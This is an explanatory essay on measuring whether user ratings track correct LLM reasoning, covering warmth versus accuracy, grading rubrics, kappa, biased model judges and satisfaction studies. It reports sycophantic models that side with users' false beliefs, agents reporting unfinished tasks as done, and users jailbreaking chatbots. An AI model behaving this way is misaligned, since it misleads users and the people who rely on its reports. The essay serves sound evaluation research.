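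*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), the most direct challenge so far, argues that researchers should ask when warmth suits a task and when it gets in the way. The Oxford training made every kind of response warmer, whether the user had asked about a bereavement or a capital city. The new paper compares the earlier study's blanket instruction to be warm with prompts that ask for different amounts of warmth and prompts that fit the tone to the situation. The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined empathy with length and response quality. They built a test called EMOFACT, which puts factual questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages.

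This tests the weakest step in the argument from the Oxford results, the assumption that what holds for one crude method of adding warmth holds for warmth in general. If a model can be sympathetic about the bereavement and plain about the capital city, then warmth and accuracy are compatible, and the losses came from applying one style everywhere. The Oxford result would still hold for the method it tested, which is easy enough to be common. Either way, a developer who changes a model's tone has to measure its accuracy again, including on messages from upset users.

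### When ratings and answers both shift

A small calculation shows how easily a change in raters can hide a change in the model. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong, and *b* the probability that a user likes an answer in which she has noticed no error. If nobody likes an answer that they know to be wrong, the like rate is

$$L=b\,(1-s\,e)$$

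If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and users catch one error in five and like 30 percent of the remaining answers, its like rate is 0.30 × 0.98, or 29.4 percent. Suppose a warmer tone raises the error rate to 17 percent, an increase close to the average in the Oxford study. If the tone doesn't affect how users rate answers, the like rate falls to 29.0 percent, a change that few dashboards would flag. If the tone also makes users slightly more likely to like an answer, raising the 30 percent to 31, the like rate rises to 29.9 percent, even though errors have gone up by 70 percent.

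Even if users were informed enough to catch every error, *b* would only have to reach about 32.5 percent for the less accurate model to match the original. That is a relative increase of around 8 percent, slightly below the 9 to 15 percent by which agreement raised quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because one is a change in the probability of pressing a button and the other is a change in ratings on a seven-point scale.

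## Scoring the reasoning itself

The like rate in that calculation barely reflected the error rate *e*, so a team has to measure errors directly by grading a sample of answers to get a reference score.

Asking graders to rate reasoning from 1 to 10 doesn't work well. Graders can mistake fluency for soundness, just as users do, and two graders can give the same score for unrelated reasons. Narrower questions that a grader can answer by checking something reduce both problems.

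### Five items to mark

| Item | The grader marks "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | the final answer matches the key, passes the test or survives an expert's check |
| Valid steps | each step follows from the facts given and the steps before it |
| Relevant evidence | the facts and sources in the answer are real and bear on the conclusion |
| False premises corrected | the answer points out any mistaken assumption in the question that affects the result |
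| Fitting confidence | the wording is as sure as the evidence allows, and no surer |

The chatbot's reply to the shop owner fails on its conclusion and its steps. It also fails on confidence, because it expressed no doubt about a claim that can be disproved with one line of arithmetic. Graders need a "does not apply" mark for evidence, since the reply offered none, and a "cannot tell" mark for subjects they don't know.

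False premises need their own item because an answer can reason correctly from one. Suppose the shop owner had written, "Now that my prices are back where they started, what do I charge if I add 5 percent?" For a product that once cost 100, a chatbot might answer 105. It has added 5 percent correctly, but the product now costs 96, so the right answer is 100.80.

It is best to report the five items separately, because an average could hide a specific loss. The warm models in the Oxford study, for example, did especially badly when users stated a wrong belief.

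Confidence is the hardest item to mark on a single answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes wording that strengthens a claim, such as "I am sure that", from wording that hedges it, such as "might". A grader can catch a plain mismatch in one answer, like "definitely" attached to one anecdote, but subtler mismatches show only across many answers. If a model wrote "I am sure" in 100 answers and 70 of them were right, its wording was too strong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that strengtheners made up 80 percent of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Mandarin and 42 percent in English, while in Japanese most were hedges. Participants relied too heavily on strengthened answers in every language tested, so a fluent speaker should mark this item.

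### Right answers from bad arguments

Suppose the chatbot had told the shop owner, "You are 4 percent down, because a rise followed by an equal cut always costs you a fifth of the percentage." The conclusion is right for her 20 percent changes, since a fifth of 20 is 4, but the rule is wrong for other percentages. For changes of 10 percent it predicts a loss of 2 percent, when the real loss is 1 percent. For changes of 50 percent it predicts a loss of 10 percent, when the real loss is 25 percent. A grader who looks only at the final answer would still give full marks, even though the rule will cost the shop owner money in her next sale.

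Grading only the final answer can also be too harsh, because a long calculation with a sound method and a slip in the last line scores zero. Language models used as graders may reward a correct conclusion that rests on a fallacy and undervalue valid logic that ends in a wrong conclusion, which *BiasScope* (2026) describes as a known weakness.

Grading the steps can catch a bad argument behind a correct answer, but it takes far longer, requires graders who understand unusual but valid methods, and doesn't work for one-line answers, which have no steps to grade. It helps if graders mark the first invalid step and judge later steps by whether they follow from it, so that they don't count one error several times. A team with a limited budget can check every final answer against a key and have someone read the steps in a random sample. That sample should include plenty of correct answers, because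 checking them against the key doesn't reveal bad reasoning.

A language model's written steps also may not describe the computation that produced its answer. The model might have picked up "4 percent" from similar problems in its training data and then composed a reason for it. Grading the steps therefore assesses the argument that the user receives. This is useful, since she may rely on that argument, but it is weak evidence of how the model will do on the next question. Changing the numbers in the problem is a better test. A model that uses the rule about a fifth will answer 2 and 10 for changes of 10 and 50 percent. If it answers 1 and 25, it used a better method than the one it explained.

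### Keys, experts and model judges

Answer keys and executable tests, which run the model's code and check the result, give the same answer the same mark every time, and tone doesn't affect them. But they check little besides the conclusion, and a test covers only what its author thought of. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that should delete inactive accounts but is missing the condition that limits it to them, so it deletes every account. The command would pass a test that checked only whether the inactive accounts were gone.

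Experts can mark all five items. They should not know which model wrote an answer or whether the user liked it, because a label alone can change a rating, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment. Blinding can't hide the tone of the answer, though, and some samples will fall outside the experts' knowledge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' two annotators set aside 16 of 110 code and mathematics samples as unfamiliar, even though one of them specialized in those fields.

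Language models are the cheapest graders for questions without an answer key. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways these judges go wrong. A judgment error comes from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, as when a judge accepts that the square root of 36 is 7 "because 7 times 7 is 36". A judgment bias is a systematic change in the verdict when an irrelevant feature such as tone or length changes but the quality of the answers does not. A more capable judge should make fewer judgment errors, but it won't necessarily be less biased.

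Lukassen and colleagues measured how often judges overlook broken reasoning. They used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the clearer one to make its argument gibberish while keeping its final answer correct. One rewritten answer correctly gives the price of a pen as one dollar, but derives it from unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that reads the reasoning should switch to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict in 62 percent of cases, and the five 2026 models did so in 89 to 97 percent. This is a large improvement, but such nonsense is much easier to spot than a false rule about a fifth of the percentage.

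The best-known bias, favoring an answer because of its position, has also shrunk. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37% of its verdicts, GPT-4o changed 21%, and none of the 2026 models changed more than 6%, not counting changes expected by chance.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Whoever does the grading, a second grader should mark some of the same answers. The share of identical marks is a misleading summary, because two graders who mark nearly everything "valid" will mostly agree even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

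$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each grader kept their overall proportion of "valid" marks but assigned them at random. Suppose two graders mark the steps in 100 answers.

| | B: valid | B: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: not valid | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100 answers, marking 60 valid and 20 not valid, so $p_o$ is 0.80. By chance, both would mark an answer valid with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and not valid with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which means the graders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

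Kappa depends on how common each mark is. If the four cells held 78, 10, 10 and 2, the graders would still agree on 80 answers, but $p_e$ would be 0.79 and kappa only 0.05. A team should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa, especially when its model is rarely wrong.

High agreement also doesn't make the marks right, since two graders can make the same mistake, and model judges often do. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, when an irrelevant cue changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it changed another's 30 percent of the time. When the cue didn't change the first judge's verdict, it changed the other's 10 percent of the time. The judges on a three-model panel are therefore less independent than they look, and when kappa is used to measure agreement between two graders, at least one of them should be a person or an answer key.

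### Errors planted on purpose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty of finding errors by inserting them deliberately. They took 500 hard questions about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they assumed were correct. They then had Gemini-3-Flash damage each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible.

| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
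| Reversed cause and effect | Higher interest rates caused the inflation, when inflation had caused the higher rates |
| Missing crucial detail | The delete command without its condition |
| Swapped entity | The wrong software library for the task |
| Reversed logic | Install only if the user is *not* an administrator |

People checked 64 of the damaged answers and found that 92 percent were wrong. The researchers also tried creative writing, but left it out of the main results because only 59 percent of those changes did real harm. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the kind of short, lazy message a user might send to point out the mistake and how to fix it.

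Two models, the stronger Gemini-3-Flash and the weaker Qwen3-8B, then revised each damaged answer, once with the user's message and once without. Gemini-3.1-Pro graded the revisions in two tasks. In one, it had access to the correction and checked whether a revision had made it. In the other, it compared the two revisions without access to the correction and chose the better one or declared a tie.

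The researchers repeated this on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using messages in which users had complained. The last two columns below cover only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not, so a judge should always prefer the one with feedback.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Cases where only feedback led to a fix | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
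|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54.0% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the running text of the paper has 42.7 and 77.9 percent, a slightly wider gap.)

Unsurprisingly, the models fixed more errors when someone told them the fix, and vaguer messages helped less. A bare "wrong", which is about as informative as a thumbs down, raised the share of fixed answers by 3 points for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker one. For errors that reversed causes, it lowered the stronger model's share of fixed answers from 84.8 to 79.6 percent.

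The judge's results matter more for anyone building a reference score. With planted errors and the stronger reviser, Gemini-3.1-Pro failed to pick the only corrected answer in 45 percent of cases. Yet it preferred the original answer to the damaged one 97 to 99 percent of the time when comparing them directly. The original and damaged answers differed in little except the error, whereas two revisions also differ in wording, layout and detail. The 205 cases were also difficult, since Gemini-3-Flash had missed the error when it revised without help.

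Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models are poor judges of answers they would fail to improve. To test this, they had Gemini-3-Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It picked the corrected answer 87.7 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72.2 percent for errors it could fix only with feedback. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed style more and substance less, and they think the judge favored the stylistic changes. In a follow-up experiment that supports this, they had Gemini-3-Flash revise answers again, with and without feedback, when the first revision had not fixed the error. When only the version with feedback fixed it, the judge preferred that version in 34 percent of cases.

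The simplest remedy is to give the judge the correction. When Gemini-3.1-Pro had the fix and only needed to check whether a revision contained it, its grades on planted errors agreed well with those of human graders (kappa = 0.81).

On the real conversations, that kappa was only 0.24, which is the paper's main weakness. The judge's labels decided which real cases went into the last two columns of the table, and each case needed two correct labels, one for each revision. So when the judge "wrongly" rejected the fixed answer in two thirds of the cases for Gemini-3-Flash, some of those answers may not have been fixed. Real complaints also often don't include the right answer, so it is hard for anyone to decide whether a revision is correct. The results on planted errors are much more reliable, though nobody checked the judge's choices between revisions by hand there either, because the researchers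 found that comparing such long answers on such varied subjects was too difficult for people.

### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found little benefit from the same kind of feedback. It studied conversations from LMSYS, where people mainly come to test chatbots, and WildChat, where they use them for everyday tasks. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which user messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70, but automatic detection was much worse. In the fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none, so some of the noise comes from the detector.

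Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of them came from users who were trying to make the model break its rules and praised it when it did.

For prompts that had drawn complaints, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one using the complaint and one from scratch. A reward model given only the original question preferred the answer that used the complaint in 19 percent of LMSYS cases and 9 percent of WildChat cases. When the model was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48 and 44 percent, still less than half.

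They then trained two small models on each kind of answer. Training on the answers that used feedback gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and no real change in the fourth. The same training gave lower scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain part of this well. A reward model that isn't given the complaint can't reward an answer for addressing it, and their test with planted errors shows that even a strong judge model can miss a real correction. But Liu and colleagues' feedback-based answers didn't win even when the reward model was given the complaint. Liu and colleagues also used rival answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the flawed original, whereas the later study compared two repairs of the same damaged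 answer.

The later study trained no models, so it doesn't explain the drop on WildBench. GPT-4, which graded that benchmark, may have missed real improvements, or the models may have become worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the real feedback before they began because it reflected personal wishes, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan. A company that trains on raw logs would have to filter them in the same way. The two papers are compatible if a specific complaint helps correct the answer it refers to but many complaints together make poor training data.

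### Do model judges like a cheerful or confident answer?

If judges reward polish, they might also reward warmth, and then the reference score would share the users' bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with 150 pairs of answers. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content. With the original answers, the median 2026 judge picked the better one 97 percent of the time. This fell to 30 percent when the better answer was emotional and rose to 99 percent when the worse answer was.

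So these judges marked down overt emotion. Cheerfulness did the least harm, but it did not help. A cheerful tone almost never made the worse answer win, and adding one to the better answer changed the median judge's verdict 44 percent of the time. The emotional rewrites probably made answers less clear, which matters a lot here because both answers in each pair were correct and differed only in clarity. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of emotion from the effect of lost clarity. The rewrites were also theatrical, with phrases like "for crying out loud", so the results reveal little about the mild warmth of a commercial chatbot.

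*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the style. A judge's written explanation may therefore be no better a guide to its real reasons than a chatbot's written steps.

The clearest result on confidence comes from an older paper, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for containing phrases about certainty or doubt, and more heavily for doubt. Such a judge penalises a model for admitting that it isn't sure, which the confidence item should reward. Zhou and colleagues include a preference for assertive answers among the 12 biases in their 2026 benchmark, and report that current judges are still significantly biased overall.

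A judge's verdicts depend on how it is set up. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested whether judges kept their verdicts when irrelevant features changed. When extra words were added, the same model was consistent about 74 percent of the time if it answered at once and 83 percent if it reasoned first. Example gradings in the prompt can also bias the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than human graders did when three quarters of the examples were acceptances, but stayed close to the human rate when three quarters were rejections. A team that shows its judge mostly good answers as examples can therefore inflate its own reference score.

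## Testing whether user signals track correct reasoning

A team that has graded a sample of its answers can check whether the grades correlate with user ratings. The choice of answers matters more than the statistics, because users reward answers for agreeing with them as well as for being right, and they leave most answers unrated.

### The validation study

1. Draw two random samples from the same weeks of logs, one of answers that users rated and one of answers that nobody rated.
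2. Remove the ratings and model names, shuffle the answers, and have graders mark each one correct or wrong against the reference score.
3. Have someone else read the user's messages and record any view the user stated before the answer came. Mark each answer as agreeing with that view, disagreeing with it, or replying to a user who stated none.
4. Put the ratings back and sort the rated answers by correctness and agreement. Write down the thumbs-up rate and the number of answers in each group.
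5. Compare correct with wrong answers among those that agree with the user, and again among those that disagree. These gaps show what correctness adds when agreement stays the same.
6. Compare agreeing with disagreeing answers among the correct ones, and again among the wrong ones. These gaps show what agreement adds when correctness stays the same.
7. Compare the share of correct answers in the rated and unrated samples.

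The groups need to be fairly large. With 100 answers in each, the 15-point difference between thumbs-up rates of 45 and 30 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, which falls to about 7 points with 400 in each. A good model rarely gives wrong answers that also disagree with the user, so a team may have to collect them over several months.

Each signal needs its own study, because a result for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't carry over to sentiment scores. In the user interviews reported in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people gave much more lenient scores when asked for an explicit rating, and those ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment of what they said about the same models.

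### Why rated answers are a biased sample

People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave a rating, which *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Qian Zhu and colleagues, 2022) calls self-selection bias. The direction of this bias varies between products. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that the ratings in a live customer-service chat were too favourable, while *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes that dissatisfied users of language models give feedback more often.

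The ratings alone can't settle which is happening. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 100 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. At least two very different products fit those numbers:

| | Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who press | Share of dissatisfied users who press | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, angry users press more | 80% | 1.25% | 10% | 100 | 200 |
| Poor product, everyone presses equally | 33% | 3% | 3% | 100 | 200 |

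There are three unknowns and only two observed counts. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a user leaves a rating depends on what that rating would have been.

Part of the bias comes from differences between topics, and that part is easy to correct. Suppose half of a chatbot's traffic is about recipes and half is about code. Users rate 1 percent of the recipe answers, and 90 percent of those ratings are positive. They rate 9 percent of the code answers, and 50 percent of those ratings are positive. The pooled positive rate is 54 percent because code supplies nine tenths of the ratings. Weighting the two topics by their traffic gives 70 percent.

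Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco automate this by grouping conversations by meaning and fitting one statistical model to all the groups, so that estimates for groups with few ratings also draw on data from the others. Reweighting doesn't help if angry users are more likely to leave ratings within each topic, so they add prior assumptions about how often people rate and how far thumbs down outweigh thumbs up. In simulations, this version came within 4 to 13 points of the true quality, while the plain average missed by 25 to 43 points. Versions with only vague assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points.

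Morandi and Viswanathan claim that a team can learn both facts from its feedback channel without grading any answers. That seems too hopeful, since the two products in the table have the same counts of thumbs up and down and differ only in which users pressed them. Their feedback was also simulated, with GPT-4's scores used as the ground truth. Their production example, in which correction raised measured quality from 34 to 83 percent, relies on their own earlier filing. Even a perfect correction would show only how satisfied all users were, and some of them would be satisfied with wrong answers.

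For correctness, grading the unrated sample gives a direct estimate. Let *f* be the share of answers with a rating, $a_R$ the accuracy of rated answers and $a_U$ the accuracy of unrated ones. Overall accuracy is $f a_R+(1-f)a_U$, so the rated sample misses it by

$$\text{bias}=a_R-\left[f a_R+(1-f)a_U\right]=(1-f)(a_R-a_U)$$

If users rate 3 percent of answers, and graders find 62 percent of the rated and 81 percent of the unrated answers correct, the rated answers understate overall accuracy by 0.97 × 19, or about 18 points. With 400 graded answers from each group, the margin of error is about 6 points. *CodeAid* (2024), a study of a programming assistant in a university class, shows that grading on this scale is practical. The researchers graded 1,749 randomly sampled answers and found 79 percent correct, with accuracy rising from 74 to 87 percent after an update.

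A team can ask a random selection of the silent users what they thought, which grading can't reveal, but many won't reply. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes an older chatbot project in which the system asked for a rating at the end of each conversation and received one less than half the time. If 60 percent of the people asked respond and 70 percent of those are positive, anywhere from 42 to 82 percent of everyone asked could be positive, depending on what the others thought.

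### How correct answers can rate higher and the better model still lose

Suppose a validation study finds these thumbs-up rates:

| | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 45% |
| Wrong | 70% | 30% |

Correct answers have a higher thumbs-up rate in both columns, by 10 and 15 points. A team might conclude that a higher rate means better reasoning and use it to compare two models. In this comparison, every user states a view on a question with two possible answers, and the users are right half the time. Model A is correct 90 percent of the time whether or not the user is right. Model B always agrees with the user.

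Out of 100 prompts, the user is right in 50. Model A answers 45 of those correctly and so agrees with the user, and it gets 5 wrong and so disagrees. In the other 50, it gives 45 correct answers that disagree with the user and 5 wrong ones that agree. Model B gives 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, all of which agree. Multiplying each count by its thumbs-up rate gives the expected number of likes:

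| User's view | Answer | Rate | A: answers | A: likes | B: answers | B: likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | correct, agrees | 80% | 45 | 36 | 50 | 40 |
| Right | wrong, disagrees | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | correct, disagrees | 45% | 45 | 20.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | wrong, agrees | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | | | 100 | 61.25 | 100 | 75 |

Model A gets 61 percent thumbs up and model B gets 75 percent, although B is correct only half the time. Fixing all of A's mistakes would raise its rate to only 62.5 percent, the average of 80 and 45.

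The team's comparisons held agreement with the user fixed, but a model can't do that. When the user is wrong, a correct answer has to disagree with them, so the model must choose between a correct answer at 45 percent and a wrong one at 70 percent. The validation study should therefore also report ratings separately for users who were right and users who were wrong.

B can get a higher thumbs-up rate than A even if users favor agreement less strongly than in the table above, where agreement adds 37.5 points to the rate on average and correctness adds 12.5. B gives 40 fewer correct answers than A and 50 more agreeable ones. If correctness adds *c* points and agreement adds *g*, B gets the higher rate whenever 50*g* is greater than 40*c*, that is, when agreement adds more than four fifths as many points as correctness.

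Those rates are invented, and experiments suggest that users favor agreement less strongly. Cheng and colleagues found that quality ratings rose by 8 to 15 percent of the scale's range when the AI took the user's side. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, or 19 percent of the range. Agreement therefore raised ratings 0.4 to 0.8 times as much as correctness did, though the comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed. B would clearly lose to A at 0.4 and roughly tie at 0.8. A reversal is therefore far from certain in practice, but a team can't rule it out without testing. The effect also shrinks if few users state a view. Under the invented rates, if only one prompt in ten contained a view and the models did equally well on the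 rest, B's lead would be 1.4 points.

### Correlation across answers and across models

The same example gives three different pictures of how likes relate to correctness:

| | Thumbs up for correct answers | Thumbs up for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62.5% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% |
| Both models pooled | 68.8% | 66.7% |

Within each model, likes modestly predict correctness. In the pooled data they barely predict it, because B gives most of the wrong answers and its answers are popular. Between the two models, the one with more likes is less accurate.

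Likes can rank models correctly even when a single like reveals very little about whether an answer is correct. Suppose users like 50 percent of incorrect answers and 55 percent of correct ones, and the models differ in nothing else that users care about. A model that is correct 90 percent of the time would then get 54.5 percent likes, and one that is correct 60 percent of the time would get 53 percent. With 100,000 ratings for each model, chance would almost never reverse that order. Averaging over many ratings reduces random noise, but it would not remove a bias towards one model.

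A team that uses a user signal to choose among answers to one prompt needs evidence that the signal correlates with correct reasoning across answers. Using the signal to choose a model requires evidence of that correlation across models, which is harder to get because few teams have both user ratings and graded answers for more than a dozen models.

### Questions and assertions in the test set

A test set made only of neutral questions would hide Model B's fault. With no user views to agree with, B might look as accurate as Model A. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much the form of a prompt matters.

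The researchers started with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten assertions, using five forms with an affirmative and a negative version of each. One form was a plain statement. The other four expressed a belief ("I believe that") or a conviction ("I am convinced that"), either in the first person or as a claim about "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 questions and assertions ten times, in 150 to 200 words. Two model judges then scored each answer from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, with up to three points each for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, matching the user's preferences and seeking validation.

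Models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher in response to assertions. Among assertions, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, much higher for statements of belief, and slightly higher still for statements of conviction. It was also higher for first-person claims than for the same claims attributed to "the user". Having a model turn the assertion into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

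Part of the gap between questions and assertions comes from the scoring. A neutral question contains no opinion, so an answer can hardly agree with it too much or avoid disagreeing with it. Comparisons among assertions avoid this problem, and they show that the same claim gets a more compliant answer when the user sounds committed to it. As judges, Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 did.

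The topics in Dubois and colleagues' study had no settled answers, so the study could not measure how often models gave up a correct answer. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study lists prompts with factual answers as future work. Other researchers have tested some prompts of this kind. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites experiments in which adding "Are you sure?" made models reverse correct answers. It also criticizes most studies for reporting only how often a model changes its answer, since that rate does not distinguish changes that correct a mistake from changes that introduce one.

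A validation study should present each question with a known answer in at least three forms. The shop owner might ask, "Are my prices back where they started?", say correctly, "I think my prices are a bit lower than before," or say incorrectly, "I'm sure my prices are back where they started." Model A would be about equally accurate on all three. Model B would get everything right on the second form and everything wrong on the third, so it would score perfectly on a test set containing only true assertions.

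### The paired test

Logs can't fully separate the effect of tone from that of correctness, because models that write warmly may also make different claims. The paired test separates them by editing the answers. In the first half, an editor changes the tone but keeps the reasoning. In the second half, the editor breaks one step of the reasoning but keeps the tone. The team compares how much each edit changes the score.

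For the shop owner, the plain and sound answer might be, "You are 4 percent down. A price of 100 rises to 120, and 20 percent of 120 is 24, which leaves 96." The warm version adds "It's smart of you to check!" and keeps the rest. The broken version says that 20 percent off takes away 20, which leaves 100, so she is back where she started. Suppose many such sets of answers give these average thumbs-up rates:

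| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 52% | 60% |
| One step broken | 49% | 57% |

The change of tone moves the score by 8 points and the broken step moves it by 3. A team that saw this score rise by 5 points after an update should suspect the tone first. A good measure of reasoning would change a lot with the broken step and hardly at all with the tone. The team should test its reference score the same way, especially if a model does the grading.

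Blind graders need to confirm that the warm version still makes the same argument and that the broken version sounds just as friendly. All versions should be about the same length, or the test will also measure the effect of length. A reward model or sentiment classifier can score all the versions directly. Human participants should each see only one version of an answer, because seeing two side by side reveals the error. They should be recruited volunteers who learn afterwards which answers were false, since planting errors in a live product would mislead customers.

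A third edit isolates the effect of agreement by changing only the view in the user's message and keeping the answer identical. "You are 4 percent down" agrees with the shop owner if she writes that she thinks she has lost a little, but contradicts her if she writes that the changes cancel out. Any difference in the ratings must then come from whether the answer agrees with her.

Nahar and colleagues offer a good method for making an answer false while keeping its form. They took 36 questions from TruthfulQA and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer to each. The models then wrote a false answer with the correct one in view, to keep the topic and format similar. The researchers checked by hand that the false answers were false, and two other models confirmed that the answers differed in meaning. Each participant saw only one version of any question.

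A cruder approach is to degrade the model itself. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) did this to a customer-service agent through settings such as limits on its output length. The agent's success rate fell from 66 to 5 percent across three levels of quality, while satisfaction scores stayed nearly flat. One transcript that broke off mid-task received 4.6 out of 7 from human raters, the highest rating of any degraded version. Satisfaction scores can therefore miss a severe failure. However, such settings may change the tone along with the content, so careful edits give cleaner evidence.

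### Studies of satisfaction and verified correctness

Few studies compare real users' ratings of their own conversations with an independent check of the answers. Recent studies mostly use simulated users, raters who read other people's conversations, or questions that the researchers chose.

Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon ran the most direct test. Simulated customers brought retail and airline problems to AI agents, and a mostly automatic check of the final database showed whether the agent had solved them. Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 of the transcripts. Of the 40 conversations they scored at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction, 23 (57.5 percent) had failed, almost the same as the 57.3 percent failure rate in the whole sample. High satisfaction ratings therefore did not predict success. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, and with 150 transcripts,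 a positive correlation is unlikely. Ratings of clarity and perceived helpfulness did no better.

Bodhwani and colleagues also tried two kinds of model judge on a larger set. One played a shopper who saw only the conversation and rated how it felt. The other saw the task and the agent's actions, and judged whether the agent had solved the problem and followed company policy.

| Score | Failures among conversations it approved | Failures in the whole set | AUC for success |
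|---|---|---|---|
| Human satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model judge of satisfaction | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model judge that saw the task and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The human raters weren't the customers and had nothing at stake. A real customer who never gets a refund eventually finds out, and may rate the agent differently then. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out tasks on websites for simulated users with different backgrounds. In 800 runs where the agent failed to complete an action, such as sending an offer, the simulated users believed 56 percent of the tasks were done when the agent reported back, but only 27 percent after they saw what had changed on the site. The checker wrongly counted some of these runs as failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop before the last step. Still, a rating collected after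 the user has seen the outcome is likely to be better evidence than one collected when the agent reports back.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes 450 mathematics tutoring chats that real people had with nine models from 2024 and then rated. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 31 conversations from this data that users had rated at least 8 out of 10, and found that 12 of them (39 percent) had ended in a wrong answer. The sample is small, and without the failure rate for the other conversations, we can't tell whether high ratings were informative. Users also submitted the final answers themselves, so some errors may have been theirs rather than the models'. Dou and colleagues also found that individual ratings were noisy. When two people worked on the same problem with the same model, their ratings differed by more than one point 56 percent of the time.

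Nahar and colleagues found that their 599 participants were more satisfied with correct answers than with false ones, by 0.75 points on a 5-point scale, and also rated them as more accurate. But participants disliked refusals far more than false answers. A refusal with a short explanation scored 1.91 when refusals were rare, and one without an explanation scored 1.23. A system that never refused and was wrong half the time averaged 3.38, which implies that correct answers scored about 3.8 and false ones about 3.0. If the system had replaced two of its nine false answers with explained refusals, its average would have fallen to about 3.26. So users can prefer correct answers and still give a lower score to a system that gives fewer false ones.

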